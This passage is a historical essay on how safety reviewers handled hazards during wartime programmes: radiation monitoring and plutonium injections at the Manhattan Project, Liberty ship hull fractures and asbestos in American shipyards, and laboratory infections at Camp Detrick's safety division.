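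A badge or a blood test could only measure this kind of exposure after it had happened. A reviewer who looked at the experiment beforehand and insisted on remote control might have saved the two men. Japan had already announced its surrender when Daghlian's accident happened, and Slotin's came nine months later. Habits formed during the race continued after it ended, and the first death was not enough to change them.

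### Monitoring the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity, the project exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert with the force of 18.6 kilotons of TNT. Warren was responsible for monitoring the fallout, the radioactive dust that would fall from the cloud. Technicians measured conditions around the test area, and 144 soldiers stood ready to evacuate nearby communities if the readings were too high, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025).

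Secrecy weakened this arrangement, even though Warren's staff had instruments, access to the area and a means of acting on what they found. The bomb's existence was secret, and the Army had not told even the soldiers working at the site what the site was for. People living nearby could not take precautions against a danger they had never heard of. An evacuation would also have drawn attention to the test, which gave the Army a reason to avoid one regardless of the readings.

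In the end, the project evacuated nobody after the Trinity test and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded by accident. Warren later advised Groves that the site was too small for another test of that size. His monitoring could therefore help in choosing the next site, but it did little for the people living near Trinity.

### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, was holding a glass vial that contained the laboratory's entire supply of plutonium, 10 milligrams. Pressure had built up inside, and the vial burst, splashing some of the solution into his mouth. Hempelmann pumped Mastick's stomach and told him to recover the plutonium from what came up.

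Nobody could tell how much plutonium was still in his body. Hempelmann asked Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, for research into ways to measure this. Oppenheimer agreed, but preferred that the biological studies be done outside Los Alamos if possible. Nine days later Hempelmann, Warren and others settled on a programme using animals and human beings. In January 1944, before the accident, Stone had already told the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was worried about plutonium's dangers, that human tracer studies "have long since been planned".

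To estimate how much plutonium a person was carrying from the amount in their urine, the scientists needed to know what fraction the body excretes each day. If someone excretes one ten-thousandth of the plutonium in their body on a given day, multiplying the amount in that day's urine by 10,000 gives the total. The fraction shrinks over time, so researchers needed measurements over many days from people who had received a known dose. With these estimates, managers could take workers off plutonium when they came close to the limit, as Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*.

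The project needed human data on plutonium. In March 1945, urine samples suggested that some Los Alamos workers had close to or more than 1 microgram of plutonium in their bodies, but the estimate relied on models based on animal data. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium: 11 in Rochester, three in Chicago, three in California and one in Oak Ridge.

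The first was Ebb Cade, an otherwise healthy 53-year-old Black construction worker who was in hospital at Oak Ridge with broken bones after a car accident. He received 4.7 micrograms, just under the old limit and nearly five times the limit Langham endorsed the following month. Doctors delayed setting his bones for five days to take samples, and they extracted 15 of his teeth. These details come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Human Radiation Experiments* (2017).

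The researchers knew that plutonium might cause cancer after ten or twenty years. They tried to avoid this by choosing patients who were likely to die sooner, but some of the diagnoses were wrong. Albert Stevens, a house painter in San Francisco whose doctors thought he had terminal stomach cancer, turned out to have an ulcer and lived another 21 years. Eda Charlton, injected in Rochester in November 1945, lived until 1983.

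Investigators later examined 16 of the 18 medical charts and found a record of consent in just one. That chart belonged to the only patient injected after April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, began to require documented consent.

ACHRE accepted that the researchers wanted to protect workers and that their results were useful. Langham used the data to build a model that was still in use, with changes, half a century later. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any individual patient, but it judged the experiments unethical because the doctors had deceived patients and used them merely as a means to help others. It saw no reason why researchers could not have gained the same knowledge in an acceptable way, since people had written to the Commission volunteering for radiation research.

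Doctors at Rochester also injected six patients with uranium to find the smallest dose that would detectably damage their kidneys.

Wartime urgency explains only part of this, because most of the plutonium injections took place after Japan's surrender and the uranium experiments did not begin until 1946. The more serious failure was in the health programme's structure. Its doctors set the limits, needed the data and carried out the experiments, and nobody outside the programme was assigned to check what they did to patients.

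### Secrecy and lawsuits

Secrecy made review harder from the start. The Medical Section restricted the exchange of information between related projects to the minimum each needed, which, according to its own history, made it very difficult to avoid duplicating work. Before sending medical findings to a contractor, it had to confirm that each recipient was entitled to see them. Some doctors who gave the injections did not know exactly what was in the syringe.

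Military reasons explain much of this during the war, but ACHRE concluded that the 1947 decision to keep the injections secret had more to do with legal liability and public reaction than with national security. A memorandum that April warned that publicity might harm public opinion or lead to "legal suits". The secrecy order nearly covered ordinary safety work too. A note quoted in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* shows that declassification staff at first counted routine checks on plant workers as human experiments, until a colonel told them that only deliberate exposures had to stay secret.

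Fear of lawsuits had also supported safety. Warren had presented medical research as a way to strengthen the government's legal position, and Langham had argued for a stricter plutonium limit on legal grounds. An organisation that expects to be sued has good reason to measure exposure and keep records, but equally good reason to keep those records secret.

The deception continued for decades. When researchers traced surviving patients in 1973, officials told one patient's doctor and the relatives of others that the follow-up was about past medical treatment.

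### What the injury figures leave out

The project was safe by ordinary industrial standards. Between January 1943 and June 1945 it recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, about 62% below the figure for private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award. This is an impressive record for a huge construction programme working at speed with high voltages and corrosive gases.

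The health divisions can claim only part of the credit, because a separate Safety Section helped contractors prevent accidents. The wartime count of deaths and injuries also ended before Daghlian and Slotin were hurt, and it could not include cancers that might appear decades later. The Army's history, finished in December 1946, said that its methods had given "complete protection" to people working on the reactor process, but Hanford's first reactor had then been running for little more than two years.

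In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government, examined the surviving records to see whether researchers could study the health of veterans who had served on the project. The best evidence would be a continuous record of each person's exposure, but many people have no such record. Health physics groups were often short of staff. Oak Ridge began monitoring in 1943, but personal dosimeters did not become standard for all employees there until November 1951, and women often received none.

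The records that do exist are easy to misread. A zero may mean that a worker received no radiation, or that nobody measured it. Some cards are illegible or missing. Keeping the lower of two chamber readings was reasonable, because knocks pushed readings up, but it adds uncertainty. The gaps are worse for radioactive material inside the body, because urine testing for plutonium began only in 1945, and at first only at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Records of chemical exposure are poorer still. Researchers can fill some gaps by estimating doses from job histories and air samples, though the average for a job may be badly wrong for any one worker.

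Studies of later deaths have had mixed results, and the National Academies summarise several. Frome and colleagues followed 106,020 people who had worked at Oak Ridge between 1943 and 1985. The workers' overall and cancer death rates were similar to the national rates, although white men had 18% more deaths from lung cancer than expected. The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but employed people tend to be healthier than the population as a whole, so a matching death rate can conceal some harm.

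Richardson and Wing avoided that problem by comparing workers with one another. Among 14,095 people employed at Oak Ridge's X-10 laboratory, cancer deaths rose by roughly 4% to 7% for every 10 millisieverts of radiation received after the age of 45, depending on the assumed delay between exposure and its effect. Ten millisieverts is about one roentgen of gamma rays, which a worker could receive in ten days under the wartime limit. The researchers had little information about other hazards at the laboratory, such as beryllium and lead, so radiation may not explain the whole increase.

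At Los Alamos, Boice and colleagues found seven deaths from bone cancer among workers monitored for plutonium, more than twice the expected number. Plutonium settles in bone, but with so few deaths the excess could be chance. None of these studies separates the wartime staff from people hired later, after limits and equipment had changed.

The public is harder to study than the workforce. In 1942 Compton had made protecting the public an aim equal to protecting workers, but the project released radioactive material into the air, soil and rivers, and scientists underestimated the effects. Hanford has released at least 142 million curies of radioactivity since 1944, whereas a household smoke detector contains about a millionth of a curie. That total includes the Cold War decades, so only some of it dates from the wartime race. Parker's staff studied how the releases spread and what happened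 to fish in the Columbia River. Many of the contamination records were kept from the public for decades, so people downstream could not have judged the danger for themselves.

The Medical Section did no research on beryllium, a light metal used in the bomb programme, and set no limit for its dust, because it thought industry already knew enough. The section's history says that a worker who became short of breath would recover completely after several months away from the metal. Boice and colleagues later found more deaths than expected at Los Alamos from berylliosis, the lung disease that beryllium causes, though there were only four.

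## American wartime shipyards: cracked hulls and asbestos dust

Some of the welded merchant ships that American shipyards built during the Second World War cracked, and a few broke in half within months of launching. Meanwhile, the shipyard workers who insulated pipes were breathing asbestos dust, which can scar the lungs or cause cancer decades later. The Navy and the Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of building merchant ships, had to deal with both hazards during the same race, and they did much better with the cracking hulls than with the asbestos.

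The United States was racing to build ships faster than the enemy could sink them. By July 1942 it was losing, according to *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a draft report by Harry Truman's Senate committee on war production. The U.S. Maritime Commission relied mainly on the Liberty ship, a slow, plain cargo vessel that yards assembled from large prefabricated sections. The first took 244 days to build, but by 1944 the average was about 42.

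Shipbuilders traditionally riveted steel plates together. The Liberty ship's design came from an old riveted British steamer, but American yards welded most of the ship, which was quicker and meant new yards needed much less scarce equipment. Until about 1936, shipbuilders had welded few merchant vessels bigger than barges and small ships. Government inspectors and the societies that certify ships as seaworthy nevertheless decided they had enough experience to go ahead, according to the official inquiry's first report, published in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944).

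One of those societies was the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body of shipowners, builders and operators. In early 1942 it wrote to inspectors and yards that finishing ships early mattered more to the nation than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability". The economist Peter Thompson quotes the letter in his study of the yards' productivity, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997).

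### Why the ships broke

On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke at its dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was still and the air was about −3°C. The crack ran through the deck and both sides with a bang that people heard a mile away, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI. Only the bottom plating held, and the ship folded along it, lifting the middle out of the water.

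Thompson found in the archives that ten ships had already suffered fractures serious enough to endanger them. But the *Schenectady* broke in view of a city of half a million people, and the newspapers reported it the next day. In late March another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two just outside New York harbour.

Steel normally bends and stretches before it breaks, but if it gets cold enough it becomes brittle and can snap with hardly any warning. The temperature at which this happens depends on the steel. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* explains that the steel in those ships became brittle at temperatures common in the North Atlantic. Cracks start where a notch, such as the square corner of a hatch or a flaw in a weld, concentrates the strain.

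Riveted ships could crack too, but a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate. Welding joined the plates into one continuous sheet, so a crack that started at a hatch could run across the deck and down the sides.

### The Board of Investigation

The Coast Guard was responsible for the safety of merchant ships, and its commandant asked for a special board to investigate the failures. Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, created one on 20 April 1943. His order, which the U.S. Coast Guard reprinted in full, confirms the date, although *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) dates the Board to July 1945.

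The chairman was Rear Admiral Harvey Johnson, the Coast Guard's chief engineer. The other members were Edward Cochrane of the Navy, Vice Chairman Howard Vickery of the Maritime Commission, and Chief Surveyor David Arnott of the American Bureau of Shipping. They could investigate how yards were designing and building welded merchant ships and recommend changes, but Knox gave them no power to stop production.

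The Board was not independent either, because Vickery helped run the shipbuilding programme and Arnott's organisation had approved the ships. But this had the advantage that the members were senior enough to order what they recommended, so they did not have to persuade a distant official that the problem was real.

Nobody knew for certain what was causing the fractures. Possible causes included bad welding, poor design, the steel itself, careless loading, and "locked-in" stresses, which a weld leaves as it cools and shrinks. The Board arranged more than thirty research projects. University of California researchers studied the locked-in stresses, while the National Bureau of Standards tested how cold affected notched steel. The University of Illinois and a Navy laboratory tested ways to stop a crack once it had started. Engineers also bent five full-size ships and measured the strain.

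The Board could see the harm it was trying to prevent because it collected reports of cracks from ships in service. Ships' masters' answers to an April 1943 questionnaire suggested that cold weather was a factor, according to *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), an online summary of a chapter in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*. Researchers took about another year to reproduce the cracking in a laboratory.

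### The repairs

The agencies changed the ships before they had a full explanation. In August 1943 they required rounded hatch corners. They also moved a ladder opening that had weakened the deck, and told crews how to distribute ballast. Yards got better at welding in a planned order, from the middle of the hull towards the ends, so that less stress built up in the plates.

The most distinctive repair was the crack arrestor, which restored one advantage of riveting. On Liberty ships, the agencies ordered four riveted joints running lengthwise along the middle part of the main deck. A crack crossing the deck would reach a break in the metal and might stop there. Builders could easily include these joints in a new ship, but on an existing one, workers had to cut long slots in the plating and rivet straps over them. Sinclair reports that about 1,000 Liberty ships were modified this way. The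 Board said the work was going ahead as fast as "military considerations" allowed, and many ships therefore sailed before they had their arrestors.

Only some of this was the Board's doing. Thompson credits its research with design changes made between February and April 1943, but Knox did not create the Board until most of that period had passed. The Board itself acknowledged that some remedies came before it. The agencies had evidently begun to act as soon as the failures became too embarrassing to ignore. The Board contributed by finding the cause, keeping a count and extending the repairs across the fleet.

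### Did the fractures fall?

The Board published an interim report in June 1944. The U.S. Navy Department's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) is dated 15 July 1946. This table's figures from the final report come from Cushing and TWI.

| | Interim report (to April 1944) | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Ships reviewed | 2,993 | 4,694 |
| Ships with any reported fracture | 432 | 970 |
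| Complete fractures of the main deck (final report: deck or bottom) | 20 | 25 |
| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| Deaths | 10 | 26 |

The number of ships with fractures more than doubled between the two reports, but the number of complete fractures rose by only five. Crack arrestors would produce this pattern, because they limit how far a crack can spread but do not prevent it from starting. The end of the war also helped, since fewer ships had to sail through winter storms in convoy. But the later failures killed more people than the earlier ones.

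Monthly figures are harder to interpret. According to Sinclair, the most serious fractures peaked in January 1944, nine months after the Board started work, but the fleet was growing quickly and it was midwinter. The Truman Committee said that 424 of the 679 fractures reported in welded ships by May 1944 had happened between December and March.

Thompson offers better evidence because he compared ships from a single yard, the California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, known as Calship. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships it built, 63 had developed significant fractures by February 1946, and 19 of those had fractures that destroyed them or put them in immediate danger. Thompson estimated each ship's chance of fracturing from the labour hours spent building it, its time in service, the date the yard started it, and whether that date was before or after May 1943, when the first set of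 design changes was in force.

For ships started before May 1943, the estimated chance of a fracture within two and a half years of service rose from about zero to almost one in three as direct labour fell from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours per ship. After the design changes, the estimate for a ship built in 350,000 hours was about one in ten. This lower estimate reflects more than the first set of changes, because the later ships also benefited from rounded hatches and other improvements made after May.

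The University of Cambridge's *Fracture* cites Thompson for a similar fall in fractures, from about 30% of ships to 5%. It wrongly describes all the early fractures as catastrophic, but most were far less severe than the *Schenectady*'s.

### What the speed cost

The link between hours and fractures suggests that the yards were trading some quality for speed. Thompson drew this conclusion in the published version of his study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001). It fits the Board's finding that, early in the war, yard managers generally disregarded planned welding procedures that slowed production.

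A few welders also cheated to earn bonuses for fast work, filling the grooves between plates with loose metal and welding over the top. One young man in Baltimore was sent to a reformatory for 18 months.

But the losses from fractures were small compared with the time saved. Thompson estimated that the expected labour needed for repairs and to replace lost service never exceeded 3% of the labour that had gone into the earliest ships. His estimate leaves out lost lives and cargoes, so it understates the harm. Even so, it is hard to argue that the yards should have gone back to riveting everything. The Board thought they could not have built ships on anything like the same scale without welding.

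Good and bad yards differed in more than speed. The Truman Committee calculated the share of each yard's Liberty ships that had developed any fracture, including minor ones. The share ranged from 6.9% at one of Henry Kaiser's yards in Richmond, California, to 52.6% at a yard in Alabama that had delivered only 19 ships. At another Kaiser yard, in Oregon, it was 32.8%. Some yards may have looked worse because more of their ships went to cold waters.

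### Too few inspectors, and the wrong test

At a hearing in New York, the Truman Committee asked John Lyell Wilson of the American Bureau of Shipping about steel. Wilson was also Arnott's deputy on the Board. According to the New York Journal-American, he said the Bureau had about 75 to 100 steel inspectors for the whole country and indicated that this was not enough. Bureau and Navy inspectors commonly relied on each other's findings. Each group could therefore assume that the other had checked, which is the weakness in layered defences that Rasmussen described.

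The committee had reason to worry. *U.S. Steel Tests*, a newspaper report from March 1943, said the committee had released statements that month from Carnegie-Illinois Steel Company employees who said the strength and chemical tests on some plates had been faked. *Steel Company Charged* reported that a grand jury indicted the company in May for concealing and destroying test records. The company was later acquitted.

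More inspectors might have caught fraud, but they probably would not have prevented most of the fractures. The Board found that nearly all the steel met its specifications, and it could not connect the few substandard plates to any failures. The problem was that the specifications did not require a test of how notched steel behaved in the cold, so an honest inspector with plenty of time could have approved a plate that would snap in a North Atlantic winter.

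The final report attributed the cracks to the combination of notches and notch-sensitive steel, and found that locked-in stresses played no major role. Researchers then turned to the Charpy test, which measures how much energy a small notched steel bar absorbs when a pendulum breaks it. Its results matched the way plates from damaged ships had cracked. By the early 1950s engineers were using it to judge the temperature at which ship steel became dangerous, although TWI notes that no single energy value worked for every kind of steel.

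The older ships still contained the older steel. In February 1952 two tankers, the *Pendleton* and the *Fort Mercer*, broke apart, killing 13 men. Each had its four crack arrestors, according to the Mariners' Museum. The *Pendleton* had run aground the previous July, damaging the part of the hull that later broke, so the grounding may have contributed.

### Asbestos in the same yards

Naval treaties between the wars limited the weight of warships, which gave the Navy a reason to weld hulls instead of riveting them and to use amosite, a light, heat-resistant form of asbestos. The Navy approved amosite felt for insulating turbines in 1934 and first used amosite pipe covering on ships in 1937. By the end of the war, most of its combat vessels had it.

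Doctors knew before the war that breathing asbestos dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes people short of breath. In 1930 the British factory inspectors Merewether and Price reported on 363 asbestos workers and found that those with the longest service and the dustiest jobs were most at risk. In 1938 Waldemar Dreessen and colleagues at the US Public Health Service studied 541 textile workers and proposed a tentative limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air. *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* (2011) describes both studies and reviews what the Navy knew.

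The Navy's own doctors had noticed the danger. In 1941 Commander Charles Stephenson, who ran its preventive medicine division, wrote to the Surgeon General about asbestos work: "I am certain that we are not protecting the men as we should." He said several Navy yards had officially reported the problem. Another Navy doctor, Ernest Brown, was more reassuring that year. He had examined pipe insulators in New York and found no asbestosis, though none had more than 17 years of exposure. He still recommended damp materials, exhaust fans and respirators for the dustiest work.

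Philip Drinker, a Harvard engineer, was the Maritime Commission's chief health consultant. In 1942 he inspected the pipe-covering shop at Bath Iron Works in Maine and found "a very real asbestos hazard". He wanted the yard to move the dustiest jobs to a well-ventilated area immediately.

### The 1943 requirements

In early 1943 the Navy and the U.S. Maritime Commission issued *Minimum Requirements for Safety and Industrial Health in Contract Shipyards*, standards for private yards with government contracts. The standards listed the jobs that caused each hazard and the precautions that would make the work safe. For lead fumes, they specified how much air an exhaust hood should draw. Yards with asbestos dust were to separate the dusty work, provide special ventilation or respirators, and give workers regular medical examinations.

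The programme told yards to bring bad conditions up to standard "immediately". Drinker and the other consultants surveyed the yards. Drinker recommended improvements in the memoranda quoted in the 2011 review, but nothing in them indicates that he could close a shop or withhold a payment.

The limits of advice were clear in 1944. Union members complained about amosite, and Drinker told the Navy's Bureau of Ships that dust counts where they worked were "very much higher than anyone would recommend". He asked for wet materials, ventilation and more respirators. C. D. Wheelock replied that water-repellent amosite could not be applied wet and had no satisfactory substitute on cold-water pipes. He suggested respirators in confined spaces.

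### The survey of four yards

At the end of the war, Drinker and three colleagues, including Fleischer and Viles, reported a larger study in *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*. The study began after an inspection at one important yard found a few employees who seemed to have asbestosis. The researchers visited two Navy yards and two private yards, counted dust particles and had 1,074 pipe coverers X-rayed.

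| Yard | Average total dust aboard ship (millions of particles per cubic foot) | Workers X-rayed | Cases of asbestosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Yard A | 142 | 48 | 0 |
| Navy Yard B | 128 | 662 | 0 |
| Contract Yard C | 49 | 196 | 1 |
| Contract Yard D | 11 | 168 | 2 |

The researchers considered dust control good below 5 million particles, and all four averages were above that. Most pipe coverers worked aboard ship, where none of the yards had exhaust ventilation for the job and very few people wore respirators. The two private yards were supposed to follow the 1943 requirements. They took some precautions in their workshops, including respirators for a few of the dustiest jobs, but hardly any on the ships.

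The total counts may well have exaggerated the danger. Asbestos fibres made up only a small part of the dust, with shipboard averages between 0.02 and 2.8 million per cubic foot. The limit for textile mills was based on workers who did the same job every day, while pipe coverers moved between jobs and also handled other insulation. But the researchers counted only fibres visible under a low-power microscope, because they believed that very short ones did not cause asbestosis.

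They concluded that covering pipes was "not a dangerous occupation", because only three of the 1,074 workers had asbestosis and all three had been in the trade for more than 20 years. They still recommended exhaust ventilation for the dustiest work, including installation aboard ship, but a yard manager who read that the job wasn't dangerous had little reason to pay for the equipment.

### What the X-rays could not show

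The three cases should have been a warning. If a disease takes 20 years to appear on an X-ray, examining a thousand people who started work five years ago will find nothing, even if every one of them will eventually develop it.

This is close to what happened. Only about 51 of the workers had more than ten years' service in the yards, and all three cases were among them. That is roughly 6% of the longest-serving group, compared with 0.3% of everyone examined. At Contract Yard D, the figure was two men out of nine. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate or to show that the work was safe. The Navy had used amosite pipe covering for only about eight years, so nobody could yet have known what 20 years of working with it would do.

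The sample was also weak at Navy Yard A, which had the dustiest ships. The researchers examined only 48 of the yard's 551 pipe coverers, all of them older men who worked in the shop, so the yard's figures did not cover the people installing insulation on ships.

The man at Contract Yard C had worked in the asbestos industry for 23 years before he came to the yard, so his case is weak evidence about shipyard conditions. His history also contradicts the paper's statement that all three men had spent more than 20 years covering pipes in shipyards.

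Drinker had been more worried earlier in 1945. After seeing a report on asbestosis at Bath, he wrote that the yard had "a fairly serious dust risk" and that others using the same materials very probably did too. Later that year he sent the Navy the four-yard survey and said that pipe covering was very unlikely to make anyone ill. He suggested sending his conclusions to the insurance divisions of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the Maritime Commission, which were worried about lawsuits from shipyard workers. His suggestion shows that the reassurance had a legal use as well as a medical one, though it doesn't prove that he shaped the findings to suit the insurance divisions.

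Later research overturned the conclusion. *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* cites a 1964 study by William Marr as evidence that insulators were at risk after all, and notes that asbestos diseases can take more than 40 years to appear. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years at one British factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Research in the 1960s linked asbestos, including amosite, to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. The Navy classed pipe covering as hazardous in 1955 and required annual chest X-rays.

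### How much could they have known?

The 2011 review defends the Navy, arguing that industrial hygiene was a young field, early exposure limits were tentative, and nobody had yet established the link with cancer. It considers the Navy one of the world's best-informed organisations on asbestos and says the Navy tried to protect people while it still needed the material. Amosite also had benefits in wartime, when fire aboard ship could kill a whole crew.

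This is a good defence against the charge that the Navy ignored cancer, but it works less well for asbestosis. Merewether and Price had already connected the disease with length of service, and the Navy had done the same in a booklet published in 1941. The researchers in 1945 included a table of cases by years of exposure. Without any later discovery, they could have seen that most of their workers were too new to the job to count as evidence of safety.

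### Why the hulls got fixed

The *Schenectady* was impossible to hide, which explains part of the difference. A broken ship also hurt the war effort immediately. In February 1943 the *New York Journal of Commerce* pointed out that a ship delivered at record speed was worth very little if it spent the next 30 to 60 days in a repair yard. Fixing hulls therefore helped meet production targets, as preventing TNT poisoning had partly done in Britain. Protecting insulators from asbestos did less for wartime production, because a man who became breathless in 1965 had already done his war work.

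Cost is a less convincing explanation. Crack arrestors were cheap compared with abandoning welding, but fans and respirators weren't expensive either. The survey suggested changing the air five times an hour in a large engine room and 10 to 15 times in a small compartment. Navy Yard B already had a cutting table that sucked dust down through holes in its surface. The air there averaged 4.2 million particles per cubic foot, while the other three yards averaged between 6 and 21 million for the same work. Replacing amosite would have been much harder, but yards could have done a lot without replacing it.

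Outside scrutiny probably mattered, though it didn't start the repairs. The Truman Committee took up the fractures after complaints about the *John P. Gaines*, a Liberty ship that broke in half in November 1943, killing at least ten people. By then the Board was seven months old and new ships had rounded hatches. In June 1944 a House committee published an interim report, Jackson (1944), *Investigation of plate fractures on welded ships*. The hearings gave officials a reason to keep going and made the shortage of inspectors public. Asbestos prompted union complaints and internal memoranda, but no comparable public inquiry.

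The two reviews differed most in what counted as proof. The Board could wait for ships to crack, change the design and see whether fewer broke. With a latent hazard, by the time harm appears it is too late to protect the people already exposed, so the reviewer has to act on exposure. The health consultants had measured the exposure and found it high, but they took reassurance from the X-rays.

The Navy had shown in 1944 that it could act on a dust hazard without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Its medical bureau measured dust as workers installed water-repellent amosite aboard ship and found levels well above the accepted maximum. The Navy called the dust a "dangerous hazard to personnel" and authorised a different covering for low-temperature pipes, although the replacement still contained ordinary amosite.

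## The safety division at Camp Detrick, 1943 to 1953

The safety staff at Camp Detrick soon found out when their precautions had failed, because the germs that the US Army studied there usually made people ill within days or weeks. Asbestos damage, by comparison, could take twenty years to show on a shipyard worker's X-ray.

Camp Detrick, on the edge of Frederick, Maryland, was the centre of America's secret biological weapons programme. The Army opened it in 1943, fearing that Germany or Japan might use disease as a weapon, and kept it open after the war as rivalry with the Soviet Union grew. Young's *Pandora's Gamble* dates the order creating a safety programme to May 1943. Vogel's *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (2021) dates the Safety Division to that August, when research was just beginning. A year later the division had 86 people, about 4% of everyone at the camp.

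### The town came first

The division had to protect the staff and keep germs from reaching Frederick. During the war, under the bacteriologist Gail Dack, it put far more money and effort into protecting the town than into protecting the staff. It sterilised the air and sewage that left the laboratories, and made workers shower and change their clothes.

The Army spent money on containment at Detrick partly to protect secrecy. An outbreak in Frederick "would be disastrous because of the resultant publicity", according to an official history that Vogel quotes. At the Trinity test, by contrast, secrecy had given the Army a reason not to evacuate anyone.

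Scientists got less help with the work itself. Theodor Rosebury, who led one of the research groups, recalled that "all the details were left to the workers themselves". Scientists routinely drew up liquid by sucking on a glass tube, and sometimes got a mouthful of live germs. A Navy laboratory doing related defensive work banned the practice in 1943, but Detrick did not ban it until 1950.

The camp hospital was not much better prepared. In October 1944 its doctors failed to diagnose three patients who probably had anthrax of the lungs, even though all three had been in a known accident.

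*Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953), a report by Dack's successor, is the main record of what happened to the staff. It lists 26 wartime cases of anthrax and 23 of tularemia, an infection usually found in rabbits and rodents. Another 18 people caught brucellosis, a livestock disease that can cause months of fever, though that count runs to October 1946. Glanders, a disease of horses, infected six of the 13 people who worked with it, all within a year.

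Nobody died, but some of these illnesses were severe. Brucellosis patients lost an average of 177 days of work. One patient relapsed more than ten times and was left with disabling brain damage. Young found that at least nine of 17 wartime brucellosis patients became permanently disabled or needed a medical discharge.

This record was ordinary for the time, and Vogel thinks it may even have been good. Civilian laboratories had outbreaks at least as bad, and microbiologists more or less expected to catch the diseases they studied.

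### Wedum's division

Arnold Wedum, who arrived in 1946, did not accept that. He was a doctor and bacteriologist, and his wife Bernice, also a doctor, had caught tuberculosis from a patient during her training. In a November 1953 speech, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Why There Hasn’t Been An Anthrax Outbreak*, he said his profession took a justified pride in "our martyrs to public health research", but that the time had come for a change.

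He had trouble finding out how people were getting infected. The division collected accident reports from the start, and by April 1953 it had 340 of them, covering 604 exposed people. But some supervisors reported much more conscientiously than others, and most infections followed no accident that anyone had noticed. *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory* (1963) reports that the division knew the cause of only 30% of infections between 1950 and 1956. An exhaustive investigation of cases from 1955 to 1957 raised the figure to 35%. By comparison, the division knew the cause of all mechanical and chemical injuries that led to lost working time.

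Wedum's staff had a good idea of what caused the other cases. They repeated everyday laboratory tasks with stand-in bacteria, sampled the air, and found that most of the tasks invisibly released germs. A worker could therefore breathe in germs and become infected during a routine task without making any mistake.

This made equipment more promising than urging workers to be careful. The division's main answer was the ventilated safety cabinet, an enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. In the most protective type, the worker reaches in through gloves sealed to the wall. A cabinet contains a leak even if nobody notices it, so the division could prevent infections without knowing how they happened.

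The division also reviewed designs for new buildings and equipment used with infectious material. In October 1952 it tested a new apparatus and found the design unsafe for infectious work. Its engineers checked the airflow of each new cabinet before anyone could use it, and again every three months. The staff had learned that people did not always adopt a safer tool after it was announced, so in some cases they went round the laboratories and replaced the old tools with the new ones.

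### Did infections fall?

Cabinets first arrived in any number in 1951 and 1952. Wedum gives these figures for people who went into hospital with infections:

| Period | People hospitalised |
|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 10 |
| 1949 | 14 |
| 1950 | 15 |
| 1951 | 28 |
| 1952 | 22 |
| 1953, to about May | 7 |

The count excludes 14 people who caught a form of encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) from a faulty batch of the vaccine against it.

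Wedum attributed the rise in cases up to 1951 to more work with infectious material, and credited the cabinets with the fall that followed. The fall was modest. At the 1953 pace, a full year would have brought between 17 and 21 cases, still more than in 1949 or 1950. If the amount of work kept growing, the risk per person fell by more than the number of cases did, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish that.

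The differences between buildings are more convincing. Wedum named six buildings that had good equipment and good supervision. Infections stopped in two of them after the cabinets arrived. In 1952 and the first months of 1953, another two had no cases and the last two had one each, including one from a needlestick. In his summary, Wedum reported no infections at all in these buildings, leaving out those two cases. In three buildings with few or no cabinets, infections occurred "with monotonous regularity".

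The buildings differed in more than their cabinets. Wedum said that supervisors in some of the worse buildings did not fully cooperate on safety, and a supervisor who pressed for cabinets was probably also stricter about the rules. Some of the worse buildings were old or cramped. The worse buildings also worked on different diseases, two on viruses and the third on tularemia, which could infect people who had entered the building only to do some other job. The division did not choose at random which buildings to equip, and a fair comparison would also have to allow for how many people worked in each one.

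Vaccines can't explain the gap, because the poorly equipped buildings were the ones working on diseases for which the staff had useful vaccines. Wedum said the vaccines were the only reason those buildings could stay open.

The best evidence comes from Building T-430, where six of the 13 glanders workers had fallen ill during the war. Its staff worked on brucellosis for all of 1952 and none of them caught it, which had never happened before at Detrick. No good vaccine existed, and six people elsewhere at the camp caught the disease that year. By the time of the report, the building had gone 16 months without a case.

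### What happened after 1953

To Wedum, it now seemed possible to reduce infections "to the vanishing point". He was too optimistic, at least about the next few years. The laboratory infections at Detrick listed in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) add up to 128 in the 1940s, 205 in the 1950s and 42 in the 1960s, although the report describes the numbers as diminishing since the research began.

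Brucellosis and tularemia infected the most people. Subtracting Wedum's totals from the National Research Council's leaves about 13 brucellosis infections between May 1953 and the end of 1959, but roughly 100 tularemia infections. These figures are rough because they assume that both sources counted in the same way. A new tularemia vaccine became available in 1959, and there were just 11 tularemia cases in the 1960s. Brucellosis fell to a single case in that decade, although the Council's timeline lists no brucellosis vaccine.

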